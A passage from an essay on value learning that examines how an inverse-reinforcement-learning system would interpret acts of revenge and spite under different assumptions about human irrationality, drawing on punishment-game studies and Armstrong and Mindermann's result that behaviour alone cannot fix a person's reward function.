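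The Teacher model has no term for spite. A Teacher with no envy and a weight w of −0.7 on the proposer's money would reject a 90:10 or 70:30 split in the proposer's favour and accept an even or generous one, which is roughly what the first group's Teacher did. An observer whose model has only envy and guilt would call that Teacher envious, while an observer whose model has only w would call the same Teacher spiteful.

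A learner can similarly mistake deterrence for a negative weight on the other player's welfare. Suppose the players will meet again and punishing now will bring the punisher 1.5 tokens' worth of better treatment later. A player with w = 0 gains 0.5 by punishing and a player with w = −0.5 gains 2, so both will usually punish. One punishment therefore raises the probability that w = −0.5 from 0.5 to only 0.57 if the learner accounts for the later rounds, compared with 0.86 if it ignores them.

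Mistakes about which options a person had have similar effects. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps her from noticing the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations, a wrong assumption about the available options often made no difference to the robot's behaviour, but in the worst cases it led the robot towards the opposite of the true reward.

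For a punisher, the overlooked option could be a reprimand. Suppose the deterrence example also included one that costs her 1 token, takes nothing from the target and deters him just as well. If she still chooses the harmful punishment, the probability of w = −0.5 rises to 0.69. But if she never thought of a reprimand, or if it existed only in the learner's model, the probability should stay at 0.57.

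Reprimands are a realistic alternative. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect harmless punishments to be as effective as harmful ones, provided that they communicate something. Someone who punishes to send a message might accept a harmless method if she had one, but most punishment games offer only deductions. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, argue that people deciding whether to punish also consider how observers will judge their values and motives. A two-term learner could therefore also infer spite from a player who punishes to look principled.

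### A study with room for more motives

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025, revised 2026) set out to measure several of these motives separately. They used binary dictator games, in which a chooser picks one of two fixed allocations and the recipient has no say. One option might give the chooser 3 points and the recipient 5, while the other gives the chooser 2 and the recipient 1. The researchers drew every payoff at random from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible games. Some of these games present choices that people seldom face so plainly in ordinary life, such as whether to give up one point to make the recipient lose four.

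Seventy-three undergraduates, in groups of four to eight, took turns choosing and predicting each other's choices, and gave about 120 responses each. Stanley and colleagues then fitted 526 candidate utility functions to the responses and compared them using a score that penalises extra parameters. The best-scoring function has seven parameters. Four are weights, on one's own payoff, on the other's payoff, on being behind (envy) and on being ahead (guilt). The other three are exponents, which let large differences count for more or less than their size would suggest. The plain two-weight formula ranked 273rd and achieved 38 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing, compared with 95 per cent for the best-scoring function, so the extra terms clearly help describe how people choose.

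The average weight was 0.68 on one's own payoff and 0.047 on the other's. Ignoring the exponents, this gives a w of about 0.07, so the average student cared slightly about the other player's points. But a third of choosers had a negative weight on the other's payoff, which Stanley and colleagues interpret as spite or sadism. They report the share as 33.33 per cent, which no whole number out of 73 produces. They consider such malice "not rare", say the share is well above earlier estimates, and suggest that earlier studies used formulas that could not represent such preferences.

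The individual weights are too uncertain to support such a firm conclusion. Stanley and colleagues tested their method by simulating players with known weights and trying to recover them. The correlation between true and recovered weights on the other player's payoff was 0.86. But they drew the simulated weights evenly from −1 to 1, whereas the real participants' weights clustered near zero with a standard deviation of 0.27. Errors too small to lower the correlation much across the simulated range can easily change the sign of a weight close to zero.

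A second check suggests that the fitting errors make participants look more spiteful than they are. Stanley and colleagues generated artificial choices from the participants' fitted weights and fitted the model again. The new weights on the other person's payoff were too low by 0.18 standard deviations on average, or about 0.05 on the original scale, which is as large as the reported mean. Correcting for this would roughly double the mean and probably turn some of the negative weights positive. Even where a weight stayed just below zero, it would not lead anyone to pay one token to take three from the other person.

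About one chooser in nine, eight people in all, also had a negative weight on their own payoff, as though they wanted to lose points. Stanley and colleagues interpret this as masochism or self-sacrifice and argue that strategy cannot explain it, but carelessness might. Participants had eight seconds for each response and earned course credit. Comprehension and attention checks will have caught some inattentive players, but these eight cases are a reason to suspect that the fitted weights sometimes reflect noise rather than a motive. The low stakes also make the apparent spite less convincing, because making a stranger lose four points does very little harm if the points are worth nothing.

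Revenge could account for some of the rest. The recipient could do nothing within a single game, but the players met repeatedly, recognised each other, swapped roles and knew how likely they were to meet again. Someone who had just received 1 point when she could have had 5 might well retaliate against the person responsible. The winning formula includes only payoffs, not how the other player has behaved, so it would represent her revenge as a general dislike of other people's gains. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that expecting to meet again probably influenced choices, though they suggest it made many people more cooperative. They say future models should include the history between two players.

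Competitiveness remains a rival explanation even with the extra terms. Stanley and colleagues warn that merging the motives in one formula could make someone who enjoys being superior look like a sadist, or someone who enjoys hurting others look merely competitive. They recognise that a single term for one's lead over the other player cannot be distinguished from the two payoff weights. They say that splitting this term into envy and guilt solves the problem, but it does not in a linear formula, because adding 0.1 to the weights on the other's payoff and on envy, while subtracting 0.1 from the weights on one's own payoff and on guilt, leaves the utility of every allocation unchanged.

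The winning formula uses exponents to distinguish the motives, but the method recovered two of the three exponents worse than any other parameter, with correlations below 0.4. A different formula, which measures payoffs against a midpoint of 3, also described 37 of the 73 participants better than the overall winner did. A negative weight for an individual student could therefore mean spite, competitiveness, revenge or a poor fit. The study gives good reason to include all these motives in a learner's model, but much weaker reason to believe that a third of people are malicious.

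### How people recognise ill will

People often make inferences of this kind about one another, and cognitive scientists have modelled how they do it. In another experiment by Stanley and colleagues, 83 participants watched four computer-controlled players and predicted what each would choose. The "selfish" player put no weight on the other's payoff, and the "competitive" player put a weight of −1 on it. These two players behaved identically in six of the eight kinds of choice, so an observer could not tell malice from indifference in those cases. They differed only when they could lose 2 to make the other lose 4, or faced the reverse of that choice.

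The participants' predictions fitted a model that assigns a probability to every combination of weights on a fine grid and updates those probabilities after each choice. It did much better than over 15,000 alternatives that sorted players into a few types, including one with just two types, good and evil. At least in a simple game with plenty of repetition, people seem to judge how much ill will someone has and revise that judgment gradually.

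An earlier model used a negative weight to represent hostility. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) gave an agent in a maze a reward equal to a weight times another agent's expected reward, minus the cost of the first agent's actions. A positive weight makes the first agent a helper, and a negative weight makes it a hinderer. *PHASE* and similar later projects kept the idea of inferring such weights from animations. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) restates the 2009 model with a robot and a piece of cheese, and a weight of zero makes the robot neutral.

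Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults short animations in which a large agent could push a small one around or move a boulder out of its way. In one, the large agent passes over a flower and a tree, so at first it might want one of these. Then it moves down and blocks the small agent's path, and hindering becomes the better explanation. The researchers stopped each of 24 animations at four points and asked what the large agent wanted. With β set at 2, the model's answers correlated with people's judgments at 0.81 for hindering and 0.86 for helping.

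The model therefore reproduces how people attribute hostility, but that does not mean it detects hostility correctly. The viewers had to choose between the flower, the tree, helping and hindering, so they could not answer that the large agent was playing or defending its territory. *PHASE* (2021), which infers social weights from animations of moving shapes, also notes that once two agents are in contact, it is often unclear which goal one is preventing the other from reaching, although what happened earlier may help.

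Punishment is harder to interpret than obstruction because it may be justified. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani and Saxe (2023) propose that observers jointly infer how wrong the act was and what motivated the punisher. The researchers described unfamiliar societies to participants, varied the participants' prior beliefs, and recorded what they concluded after learning of a punishment. Observers who already think the act was terrible can explain the punishment without assuming ill will, while those who think it was harmless learn more about the punisher from the punishment.

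Participants in MIT's *Learning from punishment* distinguished motives that a single welfare weight would merge. They rated how much the authority cared about justice, how selfish it was, whether it was biased for or against the person punished, and how wrong the act was. Only bias against the person punished resembles a negative weight on their welfare. Caring about justice comes closer to a retributive preference, or to a wish to uphold a rule.

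Observers who start with different beliefs can draw opposite conclusions from the same punishment. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in a later paper also called *What people learn from punishment*, argue that rational inference can produce this polarisation. The preprint of *What people learn from punishment* reports three preregistered experiments with 1,254 participants, in which people with more authoritarian views began with different beliefs about authorities and interpreted punishment accordingly. The model predicted that seeing more punishment could entrench these differences. A value learner also has starting beliefs, so a designer who makes it trust judges more than street gangs has partly decided in advance whose punishments it will treat as just.

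Engineers have also inferred social weights from the way people drive. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) estimated drivers' *social value orientation*, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own interests against those of others. Adding this measure reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25 per cent. A driver who speeds up to close a gap delays the merging driver, and in a formula with few other terms this can look like hostility, though he could just as easily be late for work or not have seen the other car.

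The reason for a driver's behavior matters little for predicting whether he will give way, as long as he keeps driving the same way. TU Delft's *Predicting people's driving personality* says the researchers also plan to use social value orientation in other robots that work among people, such as household robots. A household robot deciding whether to help one family member get back at another would need to know much more about the reason.

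## How assumptions about irrationality turn revenge into a value or a mistake

When someone pays 1 token to take 3 from a cheat, what a learner infers depends on its planner, the assumed model of how people decide. The earlier calculation assumed a calm player who usually chooses the option she prefers (β = 2). Under that assumption, three punishments raised the probability that her weight on the cheat's money is −0.5 rather than 0 from 0.5 to 0.996. With other planners, the same three punishments are much weaker evidence of spite, and with some the learner no longer infers spite.

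### Putting it down to noise

The simplest change is to assume that people choose less reliably. With β at 0.2, a player with w = −0.5 punishes with probability 0.52 and an indifferent player with probability 0.45. The two behave so similarly that three punishments raise the probability of w = −0.5 only to 0.61. The learner would need about 35 punishments to assign w = −0.5 the probability it previously assigned after three.

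Noise alone cannot explain a consistent pattern of punishment, however. In the Boltzmann formula, the worse of two options never has a probability above one half, however low β is. An indifferent player loses a token by punishing, so noise will make her punish at most half the time. The probability that she punishes ten times out of ten is about 1 in 1,000 under the noisiest possible planner, while a spiteful player with a high β would do so nearly every time. A learner that estimates β from the player's choices, instead of fixing it at 0.2, will therefore soon infer that spite is a more likely explanation than noise.

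Noise also has no particular target. An indifferent player with β at 0.2 would pay a token to give the cheat three as often as she would pay one to take three from him, and she would punish honest players as often as cheats. Real punishers are more selective. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008), 15 students could punish other players at the usual price of one token for every three taken away. Fourteen punished a free rider, and none punished either of the two players who had cooperated.

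A learner that can explain irrationality only as noise may also treat behaviour as random when it has a good explanation. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans simulated a learner watching a woman who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. After six days the learner assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did it, the learner inferred that her choices had been mostly random, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. If a man ignored six insults and hit back at the seventh, such a learner might first infer that he was forgiving and then that he acted more or less at random.

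### Anger

Unlike noise, anger is directed at someone. Suppose a provoked person punishes 70 per cent of the time regardless of what she wants, and otherwise chooses as the calm player does. If she is indifferent to the cheat's money, she punishes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.12, about 0.736, while the calm player with w = −0.5 punishes with probability 0.731. An observer who saw them only when provoked would need tens of thousands of provocations, on average, to favour one explanation over the other by 20 to 1. If the learner assumes that everyone has this temper, three punishments raise the probability of w = −0.5 from 0.5 to only 0.66.

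The obvious way to tell the spiteful player from the indifferent one is to watch them when nobody has provoked them. A week later, each gets the same chance to take 3 tokens from the same man. The spiteful player still accepts about 73 times in 100, while the indifferent player, no longer angry, accepts about 12 times in 100.

Suppose a woman who punished in anger declines the later offer. She probably has no lasting desire for him to lose money, but two explanations remain. She may have been indifferent all along, and anger made her act against what she wanted. Or she may have wanted him to suffer only while she was angry, so that her weight was −0.5 then and 0 once she had calmed down. Both explanations predict almost the same behaviour, so more observations of the same kind will not distinguish them.

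Treating the calm woman's wishes as her real ones is therefore a normative assumption, a judgment about what is rational or valuable that observation alone cannot settle. It is often sensible, since people apologise for what they did in a temper and ask others not to hold it against them. But someone who has put up with years of bullying may say that she only stood up for herself when she was angry, and that her calm acceptance was the mistake.

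Steinhardt and Evans point out that designers can make this assumption before the learner starts inferring anything. They imagine a video of two pilots flying a plane. Someone attacks one of them, and he hits back by reflex. Another program has to label the actions in the video before the learner can use it, and that program may or may not label the blow as something the pilot chose. A designer who uses standard labelling software accepts its label, perhaps without noticing that the blow could have been labelled differently. The learner can't correct the label from the video, because it never observes the mental processes that connect what the pilot wants to what he does.

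Neuroscience News, in *Sadism Leads Certain People to Seek Vengeance, Study Finds*, quotes a 2017 paper by the psychologists David Chester and Nathan DeWall that associates revenge-seeking with both acting impulsively on strong feelings and more premeditation. These are correlations between personality traits, so they do not show that any particular act was planned. Still, they count against a planner that attributes all revenge to a loss of control, since someone who spends a month arranging to have a rival fired has had time to calm down.

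Brain imaging does not show which state to trust either. Chester and DeWall found that when people retaliated against someone who had repeatedly provoked them, their aggression corresponded to activity in the brain's reward circuitry. ISRA's *Do People Hurt Others Because It Feels Good?* reports that participants who inhibited this response more were less aggressive. A person might inhibit it because the impulse goes against her values, or because she wants to retaliate but is cautious.

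People often want revenge but do not take it. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, cites a survey of students in which 64 per cent said they had wanted revenge, 19 per cent said they had acted on the desire and 1.6 per cent reported physical violence. A learner that assumed people do what they want would underestimate how common the desire is. The students may have held back out of fear, for lack of opportunity or because they thought revenge was wrong. Of these obstacles, a capable helper could remove only the fear and the lack of opportunity.

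### Temptation

Some revenge looks more like giving in to temptation. The person knows what she is doing, but a day earlier or later she would have preferred not to do it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that allows for this. One example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program could predict the smoker's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values.

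The planner uses hyperbolic discounting, in which people divide the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because one extra day matters little when the wait is already long. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

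Evans and colleagues illustrate the planner with two people looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she ends up there instead. Beth has similar tastes but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Alice is "naive" about her future choices and Beth is "sophisticated".

The learner starts with a large set of possible agents. The agents differ in their tastes, beliefs about which places are open, noise level and degree of impatience, and each is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. The learner calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed route and updates its probabilities, so it infers preferences and biases together. In one test, the agent went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent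 preferring the café. A learner that did not model time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared this with the judgments of 50 people, 54 per cent of whom thought the agent preferred the café. They treat the result as support for the learner, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so it is also compatible with an even split. The example more convincingly shows that the option someone chooses most often need not be the one she values most.

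Punishing the cheat might give a woman 2 units of satisfaction immediately, after subtracting the token she pays, and 3 units of regret the next day. With k at 1, the regret counts for 1.5 when she decides, so punishing seems worth 0.5. It is worth the same to the calm player with w = −0.5, so the two women will punish equally often. But if the learner adds the satisfaction and the regret without discounting, revenge leaves the impulsive woman 1 unit worse off.

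If she is sophisticated, she might ask a friend to hold her tokens, or leave the room before anyone can offer her the chance to take revenge. Either would be fairly good evidence that she would rather not take it, though she might also leave because she is afraid of the man. Participants in Evans and colleagues' experiments faced a similar ambiguity. Some suggested that Beth had taken the long way because she thought a closed restaurant on her route was open, when they knew nothing about her tastes.

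A Bayesian learner tends to prefer simpler explanations to temptation. The impulsive woman's revenge is a mistake only if her regret is worth more than 2 units, because otherwise revenge would be worth it overall, and she gives in only if her regret is worth less than 4. If she simply likes revenge, her regret doesn't have to fall within this range. Evans and colleagues describe the same effect in the restaurant example, where both the learner and people without background information rated temptation below false beliefs and simple preferences. Another 120 people, who had first seen two ordinary trips to the café, rated temptation highest. To recognise revenge as a lapse, a learner would therefore need to know how the woman usually treats people who annoy her.

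Even when the learner gets this right, it still infers that she wants to see the cheat punished. Her reward function includes the 2 units of satisfaction, but regret outweighs them. A system that maximized this reward function would do even better if it could find her a revenge she would not regret.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known rewards and various biases, then tried to infer the rewards from their behaviour. When the learner assumed that a biased person was rational apart from some noise, its conclusions could be worse than its guess before observing any behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because she has not looked far enough ahead to see a larger one. The learner assumes that she compared the two and concludes that the distant one cannot be worth much more. Similarly, if an avenger never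 thought about losing her job, the learner might conclude that she did not value it much more than revenge.

Chan and colleagues also found that the learner often did much better than this if it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. Some biases made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. For example, a prudent woman who expects the police to catch her will leave her enemy alone whether or not she hates him, so the learner can't infer her feelings from her restraint. An impulsive woman's behaviour will depend on how she feels, but this helps only if the learner knows that she is impulsive. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function. For the same reason, nobody could check what a learner had inferred about real avengers.

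### Acting on a false belief

Revenge can also rest on a mistake about the facts. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes he knew this would infer that he wanted a walk. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, similarly warn that when people give feedback to a robot whose abilities they have misunderstood, a learner that ignores the misunderstanding will misjudge what they want.

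Suppose the cheated woman cares only about her own money but wrongly believes she will meet the man again. She thinks he would then have a 50 per cent chance of cheating her out of 5 tokens, and that punishing him now would reduce that chance to 20 per cent. She therefore expects punishment to save her 1.5 tokens, the same as in the earlier deterrence example, so she also punishes about 73 times in 100.

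De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, divides the value of an outcome into what it is worth in itself and the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. On this account, the man's loss is worth nothing to this woman in itself and 1.5 tokens as protection. A learner that recorded only the total would value his loss and could go on pursuing it where it protected nobody. De Font-Reaulx makes the same criticism of standard IRL, using the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. The learner may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu.

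Most players in the ultimatum games still rejected low offers when they knew that a tough reputation could not help them, so a mistaken belief about future meetings explains some acts of revenge but is unlikely to explain most of them.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a system should give people what they want or what they would want if their beliefs were accurate, for example whether it should help someone smoke who wrongly thinks that smoking has negligible effects on health. Some cases of revenge are easier. A man about to hit a stranger whom he has mistaken for the person who robbed him would presumably be grateful for the correction. It is much harder to say whether "he deserves to suffer" can be a false belief. A designer who thinks that nobody ever deserves to suffer might build this moral view into the planner as a claim about human psychology, so that all retribution is treated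 as resting on an error. The learner would then never find a retributive preference in anyone.

### How revenge feels afterwards

People may also be wrong about how revenge will make them feel. Suppose a woman does not care how much money the cheat has, but expects punishing him to improve her mood by the equivalent of 1.5 tokens. She has the same reason to punish as the woman who expects to meet him again. If her mood does not improve, she has spent tokens without getting the benefit she expected.

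Carlsmith and colleagues tested whether people make this mistake. Their participants played an investment game with three other players, who were really computer programs. One of these players urged everyone to cooperate and then stopped cooperating. Some participants could then pay to punish that player, some never heard about punishment, and some only predicted how they would feel if they punished that player. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant a better mood, those who could punish averaged 3.52 and those who never had the chance averaged 4.79. Those who only predicted their mood expected an average of 4.53 after punishing.

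The punishers were also thinking more about the free rider ten minutes later. On average, they rated how much she was on their mind at 4.33 out of 7, compared with 2.67 for people who had no chance to punish her. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that punishing her kept the offence in mind and so spoiled the punishers' mood, while the others could decide it wasn't worth worrying about. The statistical support for this explanation was marginal.

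In a separate survey, 98 students who imagined playing the game predicted a mood of 2.36 after being cheated and 4.33 after punishing the free rider. The real players who had no chance to punish were in a far better mood than the 2.36 predicted. Much of the mistake may therefore be overestimating how bad it feels to do nothing, though the comparison is rough because the students only imagined the game.

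The experiment has an important gap for a value learner, because the people who felt better never knew that they could have punished. If a helper talks the woman out of revenge or blocks it, she knows what she has given up, so she is not in their position. The experiment also had only 15 people in each group and followed them for ten minutes after a game in which the free rider won a few dollars. A second experiment with 75 people again found that punishers were in a worse mood than people with no chance to punish (3.74 against 4.58), but it shared most of these limits.

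That second experiment also included people who saw another player punish the free rider. Their mood averaged 4.33, better than the punishers' but no better than that of people who saw no punishment. A system that took revenge on the woman's behalf might therefore spare her the unpleasantness of doing it herself without making her happier.

An earlier experiment that Carlsmith and colleagues describe gives more direct evidence that people are sometimes aggressive in order to improve their mood. Brad Bushman and colleagues made participants angry and gave them a chance to act aggressively. Those who believed that venting anger relieves it were more aggressive, but not if they thought they had taken a pill that would freeze their mood. The extra aggression was therefore a way to feel better, and some of them might have accepted a harmless alternative they believed would work as well.

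This is not true of people who enjoy others' pain. In *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019) ran eight studies with 2,255 participants, who could, for example, blast loud noise into another person's headphones. People with stronger sadistic tendencies were more aggressive and enjoyed it more, whether or not the victim had provoked them. In one study, which Chester describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the experimenters told half the participants that the noise had given the victim a painful migraine and the other half that it had been only a little annoying. The more sadistic participants enjoyed the aggression more than others did only if they thought the victim had really suffered.

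Afterwards, the more sadistic participants reported more anger and sadness. Chester compares their aggression to drinking or binge eating, which feel good at the time and worse later. Because their pleasure depended on the victim's suffering, the temptation planner fits them better than a model in which they never wanted the victim to suffer. A learner that modelled them correctly would infer that they do want the victim to suffer, and that they feel worse afterwards, which they may overlook or discount when they act.

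Revenge does not always disappoint people. Quansah and Gagnon (2023), in *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression*, review research on aggression that feels good and conclude that even very nonviolent people can experience it. A planner that models all revenge as a failed attempt to feel better would therefore be wrong about much of it. Feeling bad after an act also does not prove that the act was a mistake. A woman who reports her brother to the police may feel dreadful for months and still think she did the right thing.

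If people noticed that revenge disappointed them, their behaviour would change, and an algorithm could use that change to infer what they wanted. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) examines simulated people who were still learning what was good for them. In one set of tests, an algorithm had to identify the right reward function among 25. When it wrongly assumed that a person had finished learning, it did barely better than the 4 per cent expected from guessing, even after 181 demonstrations. When it allowed for learning but was wrong about the details, it usually did much better. An algorithm that allowed for learning could make sense of a woman who takes revenge once, finds it hollow and never does it again, while one that ignored learning might conclude that she is mildly vengeful.

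It is unclear whether real avengers learn this way. Carlsmith and colleagues say that every participant who could punish in their first experiment thought they would have felt worse if they had not been allowed to. (The printed averages, 4.00 for actual mood and 5.02 for imagined mood, seem to show the opposite, unless this comparison reversed the scale.) In the second experiment, the punishers' answers to a similar question did not differ significantly from "about the same". If people don't notice the disappointment, they will keep taking revenge, and the learner's data will show the same steady pattern that someone who likes the results would produce.

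### Revenge as a deterrent

Evolution may explain why people want revenge even when they gain nothing from it. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) argues that other people could harm our ancestors in many ways, including theft, assault and damage to reputation, and that retaliation helped deter such harm. When a victim retaliates, the aggressor and anyone watching expect to gain less from exploiting that person in future. People inclined to retaliate would therefore have suffered fewer attacks.

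The evolutionary account is compatible with two different motives for revenge. A person may have an inherited tendency to protect herself that is triggered even in an anonymous game, where it can't protect her, much as people flinch at a film. In that case, her punishing a cheat is evidence that she wants to be safe. Or evolution may have given her a desire for wrongdoers to suffer, because people who had that desire deterred their enemies without having to think about deterrence. She would then really place negative weight on the cheat's welfare, whatever the origin of that desire. A learner needs to know which aim she has, and the evolutionary account explains only the function of revenge.

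McCullough (2015), in *What Does Revenge Want?*, closely links the function of revenge to its aim, arguing that the desire for revenge is a desire for deterrence and that people who understand this could design institutions to satisfy it by other means. If he is right about what satisfies people, a helper could offer the cheated woman a complaints procedure that reliably stops the man from cheating anyone again, and she would lose interest in his £6. But a conscious aim of deterrence cannot explain the hidden punishment that Crockett and colleagues observed, though an inherited tendency to punish could.

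The woman may also want the man to know why he is suffering. *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!* describes an experiment with 1,959 participants that distinguishes three things a punisher might care about: how much money each person ends up with, whether the wrongdoer suffers, and whether he understands why. Someone who cares mainly that he understands would gain nothing by secretly taking a token from him.

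### What a helper would do

Apart from the noisy player, the people in these examples all punish about 73 times in 100, or would with suitable numbers. A system that meant to help them would treat them very differently, depending on which planner it had assumed:

| Assumed planner | What she is taken to want | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and fairly reliable | The cheat to lose money (w = −0.5) | Find cheaper ways to make him lose it |
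| Very noisy | Whatever the learner assumed at the start | Treat the payment as a slip, if it assumed she was harmless |
| Anger overrides her choices | Her own money | Delay the payment until she is calm |
| Temptation | Revenge, but not at the price of her regret | Keep her away from him, or find a revenge she won't regret |
| False belief that they will meet again | Her own money | Tell her that they won't |
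| Wrong forecast of her feelings | A better mood | Suggest something more likely to cheer her up |
| Inherited tendency to protect herself | Safety from cheats | Find her better protection |
| Inherited desire to punish | The cheat to suffer | Help her punish him |

The helper could easily try some of these responses to learn more about her. If the woman puts her money away after the helper tells her that she will never see the man again, the false belief was probably why she wanted to pay. If she pays anyway, the helper can suggest waiting until tomorrow. Each answer rules out some of the planners, but none would show whether her angry wishes or her calm ones should count.

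The method that Evans and colleagues used could in principle start with several planners and use the evidence to choose among them. But their learner considered only noise, false beliefs and discounting, so it would have had to describe an angry person in those terms. They also judged its conclusions by comparing them with ordinary people's inferences, a standard they hope later work can replace. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether someone likes doughnuts but poor for judging punishment, because observers with different views of authority draw opposite conclusions from the same act.

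### Assuming too much rationality, or too little

A learner that assumes too much rationality will infer cruel preferences that people don't have. If a woman causes a man a loss on impulse, because she is mistaken, or only to feel better, the learner will conclude that she values his loss. This error mostly harms third parties. If a helper assigns a positive value to the man's loss and acts on it, he suffers, though the woman may not have wanted him to.

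The opposite error, treating a real preference for revenge as a mistake, is easier to overlook because its results seem kinder. Carlsmith and colleagues open their paper with a woman who wrote, after the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech, that she doubted there would be "anything temporary about the satisfaction" of executing someone who had killed her child. A learner with the wrong-forecast planner would dismiss her statement as a predictable mistake about her future mood. But what people feel ten minutes after fining a stranger in a game is weak evidence about how a bereaved mother would feel for the rest of her life. She may also want the execution because she thinks it just, in which case a wrong forecast of her mood would not make her preference a mistake.

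Many people hold retributive views even when they are calm. In the sentencing experiments by Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, nobody had wronged or rushed the participants, yet they still punished offenders according to what they thought the offence deserved. Anger and impatience are poor explanations for these judgments. A learner could still classify them as mistakes if its designers defined bias broadly enough, but it would then replace the participants' views about justice with those of its designers.

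Underestimating people's rationality can also remove compassion from the values inferred for them. Someone with a weight of +0.5 on a stranger's money gains 0.5 by paying 1 token to give the stranger 3, so with β at 2 she gives with probability 0.731. If an indifferent person is moved by pity to give 70 per cent of the time, regardless of what she wants, her overall probability of giving is 0.736. These probabilities are the same as those for spite and anger, with the sign of the weight reversed. At β = 0.2, three gifts are as weak evidence of kindness as three punishments are of spite.

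A designer could avoid this by treating anger as something that distorts people's choices and pity as something that reveals their values. This would rely on a view about which emotions to trust, and the record of who paid how many tokens to whom fits the opposite view equally well. Many people would agree with the designer on reflection, and there are decent arguments for the view, such as that people more often regret what they did in anger. But people may also regret giving their savings to a convincing stranger out of pity, and they may not regret finally hitting back at a bully.

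## Why behaviour alone cannot show which assumption is right

The angry punisher and the calm one leave almost identical records, and more data alone would not separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Even a complete description of what the woman would do in every possible situation would not be enough to infer what she wants without assumptions about her wants or about how they produce her choices.

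### Every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1 and p is a planner that turns reward functions into policies. A pair is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy she actually follows. The learner in their set-up starts with complete information about π and the environment, so observing her further would add nothing. It only has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

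Many combinations of planner and reward function can explain the same behaviour. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Suppose a woman pays to hurt every man who cheats her. Her behaviour is compatible with a reward function that ranks a cheat's losses as the best possible outcome, one that ranks them as the worst, and one that depends only on the weather.

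Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in IRL. Doubling every reward leaves a person's choices unchanged, so no learner can detect it, but this is harmless because her order of preference stays the same. Another ambiguity arises because a single environment gives a person few chances to reveal what she wants, but a learner can resolve it by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. If the person may be irrational, new environments need not help, since for each reward function some planner fits her behaviour in all of them. Her words are behaviour too, so if she swears that she hates the man, or apologises to him the next day, some planner will produce those words from any reward function.

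In Bayesian terms, the learner needs the probability of the observed policy under each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

To calculate this sum over all planners, the learner needs P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. The earlier calculations about punishment worked only because they assumed a P(p), usually by putting all the probability on one planner, such as a calm player with β = 2. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

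They also use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about how badly an ignorant helper could do. *Regret* is the value someone loses when the helper follows one policy instead of the best one. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. This is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones no human has ever had, so it reveals little about how a helper would do with likelier ones. But judging which reward functions are likelier requires an assumption about people.

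### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, because they make the same predictions. Physicists would drop the angels as unnecessary, but keeping them would cause no practical problems.

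Two reward functions can predict the same behaviour even though a system that maximized one might do the opposite of a system that maximized the other. A comment below the post describes an AI system that observes how people behave after they have tried heroin. It infers that everybody wants heroin and that people who have never tried it are making a mistake. A system could reason in the same way about people who have never taken revenge.

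Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. A learner that prefers simplicity in this sense halves the starting probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. One might expect such a learner to reject strange planners and settle on something sensible. Instead, it favours explanations that nobody would accept. Armstrong and Mindermann build three of these *degenerate* pairs directly from the policy π:

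| What the woman wants | Planner | Reward function | What follows for her cruelty |
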